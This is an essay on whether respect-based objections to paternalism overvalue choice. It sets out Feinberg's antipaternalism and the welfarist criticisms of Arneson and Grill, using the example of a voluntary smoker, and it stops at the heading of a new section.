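# Do Respect-Based Objections to Paternalism Overvalue Choice? The Welfarist Replies

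## What is paternalism, and why is it said to disrespect people?

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, against her will and for her own good. Suppose Ruth, who is forty, smokes a pack of cigarettes a day. She understands the risks, thinks clearly, and wasn't pushed into the habit by anyone. She says she enjoys smoking and accepts the harm it may do her. If her sister throws away her cigarettes, or the legislature bans their sale, solely for Ruth's own good, many philosophers hold that this wrongs Ruth by failing to respect her, even if she ends up healthier and happier. Their critics, who care chiefly about how well people's lives go, reply that this objection gives choice too much weight when it predictably harms the chooser.

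The word *paternalism* comes from *pater*, Latin for father. According to Grill's *Paternalism* (2012), writers in the late nineteenth century used it mostly for the benevolence of kings towards subjects, factory owners towards workers and slave owners towards slaves. Philosophers now use it for benevolent restraint between any two parties, whatever their rank. A state that makes motorcyclists wear helmets may be acting paternalistically, and so may a husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife.

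Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, which gives three conditions for paternalism. One person acts paternalistically towards another when she interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because she believes it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise serve the other's good. If Ruth had asked her sister to throw away any cigarettes she found, doing so would not be paternalistic, because Ruth would have consented.

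The condition about reasons is harder to apply, because most laws have several. A rule against drunk driving, to use Grill's example, protects both the driver and everyone else on the road. Some philosophers therefore call reasons, rather than laws, paternalistic. On this view, a smoking ban can have a paternalistic reason, that it would be good for Ruth, and a non-paternalistic one, that it would spare her colleagues the smoke. A law can also be paternalistic when it directly restricts someone other than the people it is meant to protect. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts it as paternalism (of an "impure" kind) if the aim is to protect smokers, who have consented to the harm.

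Suppose Ruth smokes alone on her balcony. Her choice is self-regarding, which means that its significant effects fall on her or on others who consent. The definition needs the word "significant" because almost anything a person does has some effect on somebody who never agreed to it. Ruth's lungs, for example, matter to her sister and her employer. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Legal Paternalism* (1971), admitted that he was presupposing a line between conduct that is primarily and directly self-regarding and conduct that affects others more than trivially. Without such a line, he observed, no interesting problem would remain, since anyone could defend any supposedly paternalistic rule as protection for other people.

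### Hard and soft paternalism

Soft paternalism is the view that one may interfere for a person's own good only when her choice is not voluntary enough. Hard paternalism is the view that one may sometimes interfere even when the choice is voluntary. Coercion, factual error, emotion that clouds judgment, faulty reasoning and haste all make a choice less voluntary, to varying degrees. Feinberg thinks that how voluntary a choice must be depends on how grave and how irreversible the harm would be.

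Mill gives the standard example in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. He denies that this really infringes the man's liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the water. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so the passer-by cannot explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him only until someone can find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die, the soft paternalist must let him. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

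Mill's passage is a little narrower than the use philosophers make of it. He writes that when harm is a danger but not a certainty, we should warn the person rather than forcibly stop him, because only he can judge whether his motive is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to reflect. The passage leaves open what to do about someone who knowingly walks to certain death, though Feinberg reads Mill as permitting even suicide if the person truly chooses it.

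Smoking is a danger and not a certainty, so Ruth falls under Mill's rule about warnings. If she had never heard that cigarettes cause disease, a soft paternalist could stop her for long enough to tell her. Mill also accepted labels on poisons, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains. But Ruth has read the label, so the soft paternalist has no further grounds to interfere. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, imagines young adults who take up smoking because it fits an ideal image of themselves, and who know that older people tend to regret having started. Their choice is voluntary enough that there is no soft paternalist case for banning cigarettes to save their older selves from it.

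The rejection of hard paternalism is called antipaternalism, and Feinberg is its most careful defender. He accepts soft paternalism. A stricter form of antipaternalism rules out some soft paternalism too, because it protects any choice a competent adult makes freely, however badly she has thought it through. Antipaternalists also disagree about methods. Mill held that taxing drink solely to make it harder to obtain differs only in degree from prohibiting it. Arneson reports that Feinberg aimed his absolute ban on hard paternalism at the criminal law, and would let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking.

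The words "hard" and "soft" also have another use, and it causes confusion. Some authors, economists especially, call paternalism soft when the method is mild and hard when it is coercive. The mild methods they usually have in mind are nudges, the name that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave to changes in how options appear that leave every option open, such as putting the fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. The two uses cut across each other. Grabbing a man at a bridge takes force, and yet soft paternalists approve of it. A shopkeeper who moves Ruth's brand to an awkward shelf for the sake of her health uses no force at all, and yet he is working against a voluntary choice. (Whether he interferes with her is open to doubt; on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, many nudges are benevolent without being paternalistic.)

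Whether paternalism disrespects people depends more on whether their choices are voluntary than on how gentle the method is. Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter de Marneffe. A government offers gay and lesbian people free psychotherapy to change their sexual orientation, solely to make their lives happier. The policy forces nobody, but it is still offensive in just the way that people have in mind when they complain of paternalism.

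### Three forms of the objection

Some of the case against paternalism is practical. Ruth's sister may be wrong about what smoking is worth to Ruth, and a legislature that knows nothing about Ruth is even more likely to be. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) distinguishes the practical argument that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the argument that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whatever the consequences. The objection from respect is of the second kind, so it has to hold even if Ruth's sister is right and Ruth would live longer and enjoy her life more without cigarettes. Philosophers put this objection in at least three ways, and often conflate them.

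One version of the objection is that the paternalist insults the other person's judgment. Cornell argues that acting paternalistically expresses the idea that one knows better than the person acted upon, and that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is wrong. In a 2000 article that much of the later debate takes up, the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin wrote of a "special, generally impermissible, insult to autonomous agents". Ruth might well feel insulted, because she has weighed the matter and her sister treats her conclusion as if it were a symptom.

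Critics have answered the charge of insult in several ways. Grill points out that if the benevolent motive adds the insult, then it is better to interfere with somebody on a whim than for her own sake, which is hard to believe. He adds that a paternalist may be more able to do a particular thing. For example, when a smoker wants to quit but cannot bring himself to throw away his cigarettes, a friend on a hike can toss them into a stream. This point has less force in Ruth's case, because she does not want to quit. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, denies that there is any special insult. He thinks the insult is an ordinary lack of respect for someone as an agent, which people show one another in many ways, and that the paternalist's real concern for the other person makes it milder. On this view, paternalism is still disrespectful, but the disrespect is a weaker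 ground for an absolute rule.

On a different version, the paternalist wrongs someone by taking over a decision that belongs to that person. In Feinberg's terms, the paternalist violates personal sovereignty, a person's right to decide self-regarding matters, for better or worse. He wrote in his later book *Harm to Self* that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", and his earlier article compares interference to trespass on land or aggression between states. Being a better gardener than the owner does not excuse a trespasser. Similarly, Ruth's sister could know far more about lung disease than Ruth does, and be right about what would make Ruth happy, and still have no right to go into Ruth's handbag.

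Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, reaches a similar conclusion using an example from family life. Parents may make a small child eat her vegetables and give little weight to her protests. But when a middle-aged daughter comes home to stay, even urging her to eat her broccoli over her protests is objectionable. Darwall says the problem is "primarily a failure of respect", a failure to recognize her authority to demand that they let her choose. He allows that the parents would almost certainly be mistaken about what is good for her, but his objection does not depend on that.

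Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, argues that paternalism can wrong someone even when the paternalist controls only her own property, which is hard to explain if the wrong is a kind of trespass. In his example, a music fan is ruining her hearing at concerts, and a friend hides his own car keys so that she cannot take his car to the next one. Likewise, Ruth's sister might hide the keys to her own car to keep Ruth from driving to the tobacconist. She is entitled to her keys, but on Groll's view she still wrongs Ruth, because competent adults have a right that no one else act solely or overridingly for their good without authorization. This seems to condemn surprise parties and gifts, but Groll answers that people normally presume, correctly, that such kindness is welcome. The right he describes is much wider than Feinberg's and correspondingly harder to defend.

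The remaining version of the objection is that paternalists rank one adult's judgment above another's, though the two are equals. On Shiffrin's definition, a paternalist substitutes her own judgment or agency for another person's, in matters that are legitimately that person's to control, on the ground that her own is in some respect superior. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong holds, in Fox's summary, that a paternalist treats the other party as having an inferior status. Fox gives the example of two brothers, Angus and Malcolm. Angus is trying to give up smoking, and every morning Malcolm buys all the cartons of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops. Malcolm violates no right of Angus's and may well be helping him get what he most wants. But he distrusts Angus's ability to quit, and he works around him, as one would with a child, instead of talking to him.

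Malcolm is being paternalistic, but it is less clear whether he does wrong. People rank one another's judgment about engines and tax returns all the time without anybody taking offence. A defender of this version has to explain why ranking a person's judgment about her own life is different. The most likely explanation is that the decision is hers to make, which leads back to Feinberg and Darwall.

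### What welfarists care about

The critics start from welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for her. Philosophers have three main theories of welfare. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or would want if she were well informed. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whatever she thinks of them.

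What is good for Ruth depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would weigh the pleasure of her cigarettes against the misery of a possible illness and the pleasures of the years she may lose. A desire theorist would ask what she wants most across her whole life, and the answer could favour smoking. On an objective list theory, her health counts even if she doesn't care about it. Grill shows that hard paternalists need not rely on an objective list. A person may agree that a treatment would do her more good than harm and still refuse it out of fear, or to spare her family the expense. Someone who overrides her can then serve her good as she herself sees it.

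A welfarist judges acts and policies, wholly or mainly, by how well people's lives go. Welfarists can disagree about which theory of welfare is right. They can also value choice highly, because people often know what suits them and because running one's own life may be part of living well. They need not be keen on bans. Arneson, who argues from the welfarist side, thinks paternalism can be acceptable and even required, which is a much weaker claim than that it is generally desirable. He notes that interferences differ enormously in what they take away, from a seat belt rule to a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice in a person's life.

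The welfarist objects that only Ruth's own good weighs against her right to choose, and that this good may be very great when the loss of choice is slight. He thinks that protecting her choice however much it harms her means caring more about her choosing than about how her life goes.

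## Does it matter so much that a harmful choice was voluntary?

Arneson makes this complaint chiefly against Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986), volume 3 of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. Feinberg rejects legal paternalism, the doctrine that preventing harm to the person who acts is always a good reason for a criminal law. He thinks preventing the harm is no reason at all if she chose it voluntarily enough. On this view, a legislature that wants to jail people for selling Ruth cigarettes must justify the law by something other than the damage to her lungs.

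Feinberg bases this on personal sovereignty, and he takes the comparison with sovereign states seriously. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), lectures that later became most of a chapter of the book, he calls sovereignty "an all or nothing concept". His example is that a single foreign fishing boat in a nation's waters infringes its sovereignty, just as a squadron of fighter jets over its capital does. The jets are a graver infringement, but a neighbour who respects the nation's sovereignty will not excuse the boat because it is small and the fishing is good.

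Feinberg then considers four ways in which a person's right to choose might relate to her good. The right might exist only because choosing for oneself usually turns out well. Or choosing might always turn out better than being overruled, because interference does more damage than any foolish choice could. (Feinberg thinks this idea tempted Mill, who could not have proved it.) Or the right and the good might have equal standing, so one has to weigh them case by case. Feinberg prefers the fourth possibility, that the right comes first even when using it will leave the person worse off. He thinks a right that others may weigh against her good has lost its "trumping effect".

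Feinberg asks people who find this absurd to imagine being the one overruled. Hardly anyone makes a bad choice because it is bad. If a person has a fact wrong, she will be glad to have it corrected. If she disagrees with her protector about which risks are worth taking, she will not want his values to replace hers. If she knows the choice is bad for her but makes it anyway, for a cause or an immediate pleasure, she would also rather be left alone. Feinberg adds that people who regret a choice do not always wish someone had forced them out of it. Ruth might decide at seventy that she was a fool to smoke, and still be glad that her sister never took her cigarettes away.

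This describes well how it feels to be overruled, but it is less convincing as an argument that no one ever should be, because hard paternalists think a person's wish to be left alone when she chooses may sometimes be overridden.

### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Almost no choice is free of every defect that lowers voluntariness, so Feinberg asks only that a choice be "voluntary enough", by a standard that rises with the gravity of the harm. If someone mistakes a shaker of white poison for salt, her mistake is serious enough that a friend may take the shaker from her. But nobody may confiscate a dull novel she bought because of a misleading blurb, even though that choice also rested on a mistake.

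Feinberg's scale measures how voluntary a choice is, not how sensible it is. If a calm, well-informed adult chooses something dreadful, he would protect her right to choose it. He would even protect a voluntary choice to give up future freedom. He says that if Canada's parliament voted to join the United States and foreign threats prevented it, the threats would violate Canada's sovereignty even though they preserved its independence. In the same way, an adult is entitled to give up options that she will later wish she had.

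Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, calls the rising standard a compromise between pure antipaternalism and consequentialism, the view that one should judge acts by their results. On Feinberg's account, the harm to Ruth cannot justify interfering with her once her choice is voluntary enough. But the size of that harm helps determine how voluntary is enough, so her good indirectly influences the verdict. Feinberg would answer that his concern throughout is to keep people from suffering harm "that they have not truly chosen to suffer". Risking her life should require more certainty that she means it than risking ten dollars does. That seems right, but he then needs a point on the scale of voluntariness at which the harm stops mattering altogether.

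### Can a right against paternalism be absolute?

Arneson begins his attack by observing that each right protects some interest, but infringing the right may damage that interest a great deal or hardly at all. A right against theft covers a spare shirt button as well as a house. The right not to be killed forbids shooting a man who has fallen from a tall building and will hit the ground in two seconds, though he loses almost nothing by being shot.

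The right against paternalism protects a person's interest in running her own life. An absolute right would forbid a seat belt law, which hardly affects that interest, as well as a theocracy, which almost destroys it, even if seat belts save many drivers' lives. Arneson thinks one should interfere when doing so barely affects someone's control of her life and prevents an enormous harm to her. He calls it "fanaticism" to refuse in such cases.

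Non-welfarists can also accept this argument. Arneson intends it for anyone who believes in rights, including a right to self-determination, and it requires only that rights can sometimes yield. Arneson himself believes that every right can yield. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes rights as spongy constraints around a core of iron, and he replies that they are "spongy all the way through". A reader who thinks that some rights never yield, such as the right not to be tortured, can reject that claim and still agree with Arneson about seat belts.

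Arneson allows that there is an absolute right to respect, but only in the sense of a right to be treated as the correct moral principles require, whatever those principles are. This does not settle whether paternalism is permissible, since Ruth's sister could accept that Ruth has this right and still argue that the correct principles permit her to throw away the cigarettes.

Feinberg recognized that trivial choices pose a difficulty for his view. Malm (2005) explains in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* that, on this view, neither the size of the harm nor the slightness of the coercion can justify interfering with a voluntary choice. Feinberg therefore advises that liberals who are tired of defending people's right not to wear seat belts should not call seat belt laws minor invasions of autonomy. He thinks they would do better to limit sovereignty to the critical decisions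 of a life, such as what career to enter, whom to marry, which church to join and whether to have children. Seat belt laws would then not infringe sovereignty, and the right to it could remain absolute.

Redrawing the boundary avoids the seat belt example but creates two serious problems. Decisions do not divide neatly into two kinds, so Ruth and her sister could disagree about whether smoking is a critical decision or a habit. The narrower right also leaves out many of the cases people actually dispute, since helmets, seat belts and perhaps cigarettes would fall outside it. Scoccia (2013), in *The right to autonomy and the justification of hard paternalism*, argues that an absolute right like Feinberg's is quite implausible unless its scope has some such limits. He finds it unclear whether the Kantian moral theory that philosophers usually invoke to support the right can justify those limits.

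Feinberg lets a government count the harm that smokers do themselves when it sets a tax on cigarettes, and Arneson asks why that harm should stop counting when the government writes its criminal code. Feinberg says that prison and public condemnation are a different kind of coercion from taxation. This is a good reason to require a much stronger case before making something a crime, but it does not show that harm to the smoker should count for nothing.

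### The war on two fronts

Feinberg's position lies between that of the hard paternalist and that of the hard antipaternalist, who protects even a competent adult's badly considered choices. Arneson next argues that this leaves Feinberg fighting "a war on two fronts", and that what he needs to say against each opponent weakens his case against the other.

Most people would object that the hard antipaternalist lets people ruin themselves for nothing, and so cares too little about how their lives go. Feinberg cannot make this objection, because he too lets people ruin themselves for nothing, provided that they do it voluntarily enough. His comparison of persons with nations does not help him, because a nation's sovereignty includes the right to govern itself foolishly. If the Mexican government based its domestic policies on demonstrably false theories, nobody would think that the United States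 could send in troops to stop it without violating Mexico's right to govern itself. Arneson asks why sovereign persons may not also act on delusions if sovereign nations may.

Feinberg's own account of where the comparison between nations and individuals fails makes this harder to answer. Outsiders may intervene when a government tries to exterminate some of its people, because those people have rights of their own, whereas a person's organs and desires have no rights that could justify intervening on their behalf. Feinberg concludes that individuals have an even better claim to sovereignty than nations do. If so, it is odd that individuals should lose their sovereignty by being careless.

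Feinberg's explanation in *Harm to Self* is that insufficiently voluntary choices are "the genuine choices of no one at all", so protecting a person from them is like protecting her from a stranger. Arneson thinks this is an exaggeration. He imagines a man who decides on impulse to race his car along a windy, foggy road. The decision is hasty, but the man is hasty by character and proud of it, and he would stand by the decision even if it turned out badly. If someone took his keys, he would sincerely object that it was his life and nobody else's.

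Feinberg would like to answer the hard paternalist by appealing to people's right to run their own lives. But he has just allowed others to stop the man with the car, who was running his own life in his own way. Arneson calls what remains "personal sovereignty lite". Feinberg has to say that a choice just above the line deserves complete protection while a nearly identical choice just below it deserves none. Arneson doubts that such a small difference can matter this much. He notes that a lucky person could have a splendid life without ever choosing very carefully, while an unlucky person could make a long series of highly voluntary choices that all end in disaster. He concludes that voluntary choice is a useful tool, and that Feinberg has made a fetish of it.

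Arneson has attacked Feinberg from both sides. In *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), he defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism and complained that Feinberg had severely hedged it by exempting nonvoluntary conduct. He later wrote that he had been trying to defend something close to hard antipaternalism, "not very consistently or successfully".

I expect Feinberg's view to hold up better on one of these points than Arneson suggests. Grill, who also rejects antipaternalism, points out that hard antipaternalists must draw a line too. Even they let others stop an infant from hurting himself, or stop someone who is acting at gunpoint. So they accept that competence and freedom from duress matter, and both come in degrees. Grill concludes that no reasonable person would protect every choice, however involuntary. If so, Feinberg is no worse off than the hard antipaternalist for having to say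 how voluntary a choice must be.

Feinberg can also say more about why voluntariness matters. A person who swallows poison thinking it is salt has not chosen to be poisoned, and we can object to leaving her alone without taking any view on what makes a life go well. This reply works well for mistakes of fact, but less well for the man in the fog, who knows what fog is and whose only failing is that he didn't stop to think. A hard paternalist can also object that chosen harms still count for something, even if unchosen ones are worse.

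### Hunters, and a disappointed young man

When someone proposes a paternalistic law that looks sensible, Feinberg ingeniously argues either that it is less sensible than it looks or that one can justify it without being a hard paternalist. Suppose a law requires everyone who walks in the woods in hunting season to wear bright red, so that hunters don't mistake them for deer. Some walkers would otherwise wear brown coats without thinking about the danger, and a soft paternalist may protect them. Others would end up in public hospitals at the taxpayer's expense. A hunter who shot a walker by accident would also have to live with having done so. None of these reasons involves protecting people from risks they have voluntarily accepted.

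Arneson removes the reasons one at a time. He first supposes that everyone knows about the danger, so nobody enters the woods in brown without meaning to run the risk. Perhaps young people in the area have come to admire flamboyant risk-taking for its own sake. He then supposes that the state makes them buy insurance that covers every cost of an accident, and that the hunters take reasonable care but feel no guilt when they shoot a walker. Only the walkers now stand to lose anything. Arneson is still as sure as before that the law is good, and he infers that the walkers' own safety was the real reason for it.

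People who do not share his reaction will get little from the example, and those who do may have trouble imagining hunters who feel nothing. Feinberg could also treat the colour of a coat as too trivial for sovereignty to cover, but that is awkward once Arneson adds that the walkers admire risk-taking and have built a way of life around it. The brown coat then matters to them much as a habit matters to a nun. This makes the example a better test of Feinberg's view than it first appears, but also a harder one for Arneson, because the law now takes away more than a choice of coat.

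Arneson doubts that examples can settle which paternalistic laws a country should have, because real laws are blunt, officials administer them badly, and their side effects are hard to foresee. Examples can only count against a right that is supposed to hold without exception. Even a far-fetched example can do this, because such a right has to hold in far-fetched cases too.

In Arneson's last example, the Pouting Young Adult, a competent young man who is neither ill nor deceived wants to end his life over a disappointment that he knows he would get over. On Feinberg's view the criminal law may not interfere, and Arneson thinks Feinberg must say the same about friends who would stop the man by force. Narrowing sovereignty to critical decisions does not help Feinberg here, since no decision is more critical. In practice a soft paternalist would step in almost every time, because so few people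 in such distress are thinking clearly and because the standard of voluntariness is highest when the harm is death. But Feinberg accepts that such a choice could be voluntary, and he calls a similar case the "litmus test for distinguishing the paternalist from the liberal". Arneson admires Feinberg's candour but thinks he gives the wrong answer.

To explain what has gone wrong, Arneson proposes that everyone has a duty not to waste her life. Life is normally a precious opportunity to achieve something good for oneself or others, and a person is like a steward of her life, with wide freedom to use it but no freedom to let it go to ruin. The duty is undemanding, since a wide range of lives that benefit oneself or others would fulfil it. Arneson thinks coercion would still be wrong when a life falls slightly short of this range, and might be justified only when it falls far short. The duty also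 weakens as life has less to offer, so it does not require someone with a painful terminal illness to go on living.

Ruth does not violate this duty by smoking. She may have a job she is good at and friends who would miss her, and nobody would say she was wasting her life because she smokes on the balcony. If her sister or the legislature may interfere at all, it must be because her health matters a great deal and cigarettes matter much less. The duty may not even be needed to judge the young man's case. One could simply think that he has fifty good years ahead of him and that a passing disappointment is a poor reason to lose them.

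Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, agrees that Arneson's proposal fits our intuitions about such cases. He objects that it requires an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, one that draws on an ideal of how people should live as well as on what they want. Edmundson thinks this is a serious drawback. He grants that it may be worth accepting, but says that Arneson plays it down, and that Feinberg thought it serious enough to be a powerful case against paternalism. The objection has some force against the duty to live well, because a state that enforces it has to decide what living well is. It has much less force against the example of the hunters, because hardly anyone needs an ideal of how to live in order to want not to be shot.

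Arneson's conclusion is narrower than his tone sometimes suggests. He thinks that Feinberg found the best arguments against hard paternalism and that, since these fail, no principled case against it succeeds. A legislature might accept this and still not ban cigarettes, because a ban would create a black market or because legislators feared they would go on to ban other things. Shafer-Landau (2005), in *Liberalism and Paternalism*, is more hesitant. He writes that Feinberg's case once convinced him but that he is now less sure. This makes him uneasy, because he has strong liberal instincts and would like to justify them.

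### Reasons that do not count

Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, tries to say exactly what an antipaternalist like Feinberg believes by separating two complaints that people make when they call something paternalistic. One is that somebody has given a person's liberty too little weight against her welfare. Anyone can make this complaint, including a welfarist. The principled antipaternalist complains that her welfare was counted at all. On this view, the fact that a restriction would do Ruth good should not count in its favour even slightly. Grill calls this invalidating a reason, as opposed to outweighing it.

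Invalidation is peculiar because the same reason remains good elsewhere. Ruth's health is a reason for her doctor to give her an appointment, and if the doctor can see only one patient, it may outweigh someone else's lesser needs. That person's needs might in turn justify restricting Ruth's liberty. Yet Ruth's health does not count at all as a reason to restrict her own liberty. No ranking of health, liberty and the needs of others by importance can produce this pattern, so the antipaternalist has to explain why a reason should stop counting only in this case.

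Grill argues that it shouldn't matter so much whether a harmful choice was voluntary, and his argument doesn't assume that anyone is mistaken about her own good. He imagines a well-informed and collected woman about to cross a bridge. She has slightly misjudged how much weight it will bear, and we have studied it more carefully and know that it will almost certainly collapse. Grill thinks that her choice is highly voluntary and that we should obviously stop her. This is not a very good example against Feinberg, because he thinks a serious mistake of fact makes a choice less voluntary, and his standard for voluntariness is extremely demanding when the mistake is likely to be fatal. Grill concedes that Feinberg can justify stopping her because this standard rises with the danger.

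His better example is of a woman about to perform a dangerous stunt. Her choice is perfectly voluntary. Stopping her would restrict her liberty, but it would also spare her a risk of injury and spare a passer-by a smaller one. Suppose the reason to respect her liberty has a strength of 10, the reason to protect the passer-by 8, and the reason to protect her own health 3. The reasons for stopping her add up to 11, so we should stop her. If her own health does not count, they come to only 8, so we should let her go ahead. But she may agree with us about how much her health matters, and even that it is a valid reason for stopping her. Perhaps she just cares less than she should about the passer-by. It is strange that we should have to ignore a reason she herself accepts.

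Feinberg could reply that if the danger to the passer-by is not enough to justify stopping her, we should not count her own good to make up the difference. But people do this all the time. Suppose that Ruth's smoke drifts through a neighbour's window, and the building's managers can't decide whether this is bad enough to justify banning smoking on balconies. One of them might naturally add that giving up would be good for Ruth. A strict antipaternalist must say that this remark is irrelevant, even as a tie-breaker.

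Most people think that a thirteen-year-old's liberty matters and that her parents should weigh it against her good. Grill also asks why such weighing should be appropriate for her but forbidden for an adult. Perhaps interference harms adults more and helps them less, but then weighing will already favour leaving them alone. Darwall would answer that an adult has authority over her own life, which is different from having a more valuable kind of liberty. Grill would ask what gives her this authority. It can't be her legal status, because a principle about paternalism should help us decide when people ought to come of age.

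Lastly, Grill develops Arneson's point about the line. If a person is about to do something that will kill her, and her choice is just short of voluntary enough, we have an overwhelming reason to stop her. If one more scrap of information then takes her across the line, stopping her becomes overwhelmingly wrong. Thresholds are often harmless, as when an engineer declares a bridge safe, but here a trivial improvement in someone's thinking means that the whole value of her life no longer counts. Grill suggests that antipaternalists should gradually give her good less weight as her choice becomes more voluntary, instead of ignoring it beyond a certain point.

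### Would a weighty right do instead?

Many people who object to paternalism would readily accept that the right to make one's own decisions isn't absolute. They may think that Ruth's right is weighty, and that it takes much more than a modest improvement in her health to justify overriding it. Arneson allows for this view by distinguishing a strong right of autonomy, which nothing outweighs, from a weak one, which sufficiently bad consequences can outweigh. Most of his arguments apply only to the strong right. Someone who believes in the weak right can accept the seat belt law and the red coats, and can agree that someone should stop the young man.

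She can also deal with the war on two fronts. If a right becomes weightier as the choice becomes more voluntary, she doesn't have to rely on a single cutoff for voluntariness, as Feinberg did. The man in the fog has a claim to be left alone, and he would have a stronger one if he had thought about his choice.

Feinberg would say that she has given in to paternalism. Of the four relations between right and good, he describes the one that weighs them against each other as a modest kind of paternalism. By the usual definitions he is correct, and she is a hard paternalist. But we can infer little from the label about how often she would override a voluntary choice. Someone who would interfere only to save a life has far more in common with Feinberg than with a legislator who wants to regulate desserts.

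A more serious worry is that a right that can be outweighed may be no different from a value. On Grill's account, a person who merely gives liberty a lot of weight has no distinctive doctrine, because everyone thinks each value should get the weight it deserves. But he also allows for a partial filter, which would be distinctive. It lets a person's good count, but at a reduced rate. Suppose Ruth's good counts at a tenth of its usual strength when it is a reason for restricting her. Her sister may then drag her from the path of a bus, but may not throw away Ruth's cigarettes merely because Ruth would be somewhat better off without them.

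In the stunt example, a partial filter still gives the wrong answer if it is strong enough. With the numbers above, we may stop the woman only if her health counts at more than two-thirds of its strength. Grill points out that one can construct such a case for any discount. He also admits that the cases become less convincing as the discount gets smaller, because the reasons for and against interfering are then nearly equal and a wrong answer is not a serious failing.

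Overriding a right can also create an obligation to the person who holds it, even when overriding it is justified. In a familiar example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks a window to get into a stranger's cabin and save her own life. She does nothing wrong, but she owes the owner an explanation and a new window. Similarly, Ruth's sister might be justified in overriding her and still owe her an apology, which she would not owe if Ruth's choice counted only as one factor in Ruth's welfare. The comparison is not perfect, because the hiker takes from one person to save another, while Ruth's sister would be acting for the same person whose right she infringes. But people do apologize to friends whose car keys they have hidden, and those apologies seem to make sense.

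So a weighty right survives Arneson's attack and keeps much of what made the objection from respect attractive. But unlike the right Feinberg wanted, it does not settle by itself whether anyone may take Ruth's cigarettes. That depends on how much she stands to lose by smoking, how much the choice is worth to her, and how heavily the right should count on top of that.

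## Does a ban on paternalism favour people who already choose well?

So far we have weighed only Ruth's own good against her right to choose. But a ban on cigarettes would apply to millions of other smokers, some of whom are much worse than Ruth at working out what is good for them. Arneson thinks antipaternalism looks less attractive once we ask who benefits from it.

For simplicity he divides people into good choosers and poor choosers, although skill at choosing is a matter of degree. Good choosers owe much of their skill to their genes and upbringing, which they did nothing to earn. They also tend to have better lives. Someone who always chose perfectly would gain almost nothing from a paternalistic law, though it might save her the time it takes to turn down bad options. A poor chooser could gain a great deal over a lifetime, because she might have taken the options the law removes.

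Feinberg's soft paternalism protects poor choosers only when their bad choices are not voluntary enough. Arneson infers that wherever Feinberg sets his standard of voluntariness, choices that meet it will tend to turn out worse for poor choosers than for good ones. He concludes that antipaternalism "looks to be an ideology of the good choosers", which benefits people who are already better off at the expense of the needy and vulnerable.

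Arneson had already argued this way in *Paternalism, Utility, and Fairness* (1989). In a passage that Voigt (2015) quotes in *Paternalism and equality*, he writes that a ban on paternalism "gives to the haves and takes from the have-nots". The word "takes" is apt only if poor choosers have a claim to protection. A libertarian could say instead that the paternalist takes options away from good choosers, who would have used them well. Each policy leaves somebody worse off than the other would, so Arneson needs a reason to care more about what poor choosers lose.

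### Priority to the worse off

His reason is prioritarianism, the view that benefits count for more the worse off the recipient is. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a good chooser has a lifetime welfare of 100 and a poor chooser has 36. A law removes an option that the good chooser uses well and the poor chooser uses badly. The good chooser falls to 95 and the poor chooser rises to 40. Total welfare drops from 136 to 135, so someone who cared only about the total would oppose the law.

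A prioritarian could take the square root of each person's welfare before adding, so that an extra point counts for less the more points a person already has. The square roots add up to 16 without the law (10 + 6) and to about 16.07 with it (about 9.75 + 6.32). The prioritarian therefore favours the law, and would do so as long as the good chooser lost less than about 6.4 points.

Prioritarianism doesn't require square roots, however, and a milder version can give the opposite answer. If we raise each person's welfare to the power of 0.9 instead, the law lowers the sum from about 88.25 to 87.91, so the prioritarian opposes it. Even people who agree that the worse off should come first may therefore disagree about a particular ban, and they would need fairly good estimates of its effect on each group.

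A welfarist who gives no priority to the worse off may end up protecting privileged people more than disadvantaged ones. Pedersen (2023), in *For the Greater Individual and Social Good*, considers two twenty-year-olds, one privileged and with 60 years left to live, the other disadvantaged and with 40. If each is about to do something equally reckless, stopping the privileged one saves more years of life, so a paternalist who wanted only to do as much good as possible would have a stronger reason to stop her. Pedersen finds this unfair and thinks that giving extra weight to the worse off can correct it.

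None of this would persuade Feinberg. Priority gives a benefit more weight when the person is badly off, but he thinks a benefit gained by overriding a voluntary choice has no weight to begin with. Arneson admits that his argument belongs entirely to the part of morality that deals with well-being, and claims only that it makes the right of autonomy look less attractive. The argument should matter more to people who think the right is weighty but not absolute. They already weigh a person's good against that person's right to choose, and now have a reason to give the good more weight if the person is badly off.

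In the invented example, the good chooser loses five points because the law restricts her for the sake of other people, so it isn't paternalistic towards her. Feinberg accepts this sort of side effect when the red coat law restricts willing risk-takers to protect thoughtless walkers. He would object here because the people the law protects have chosen voluntarily enough. The fairness argument therefore depends on Arneson's earlier arguments that voluntariness does not settle the matter.

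### Volunteers for risky research

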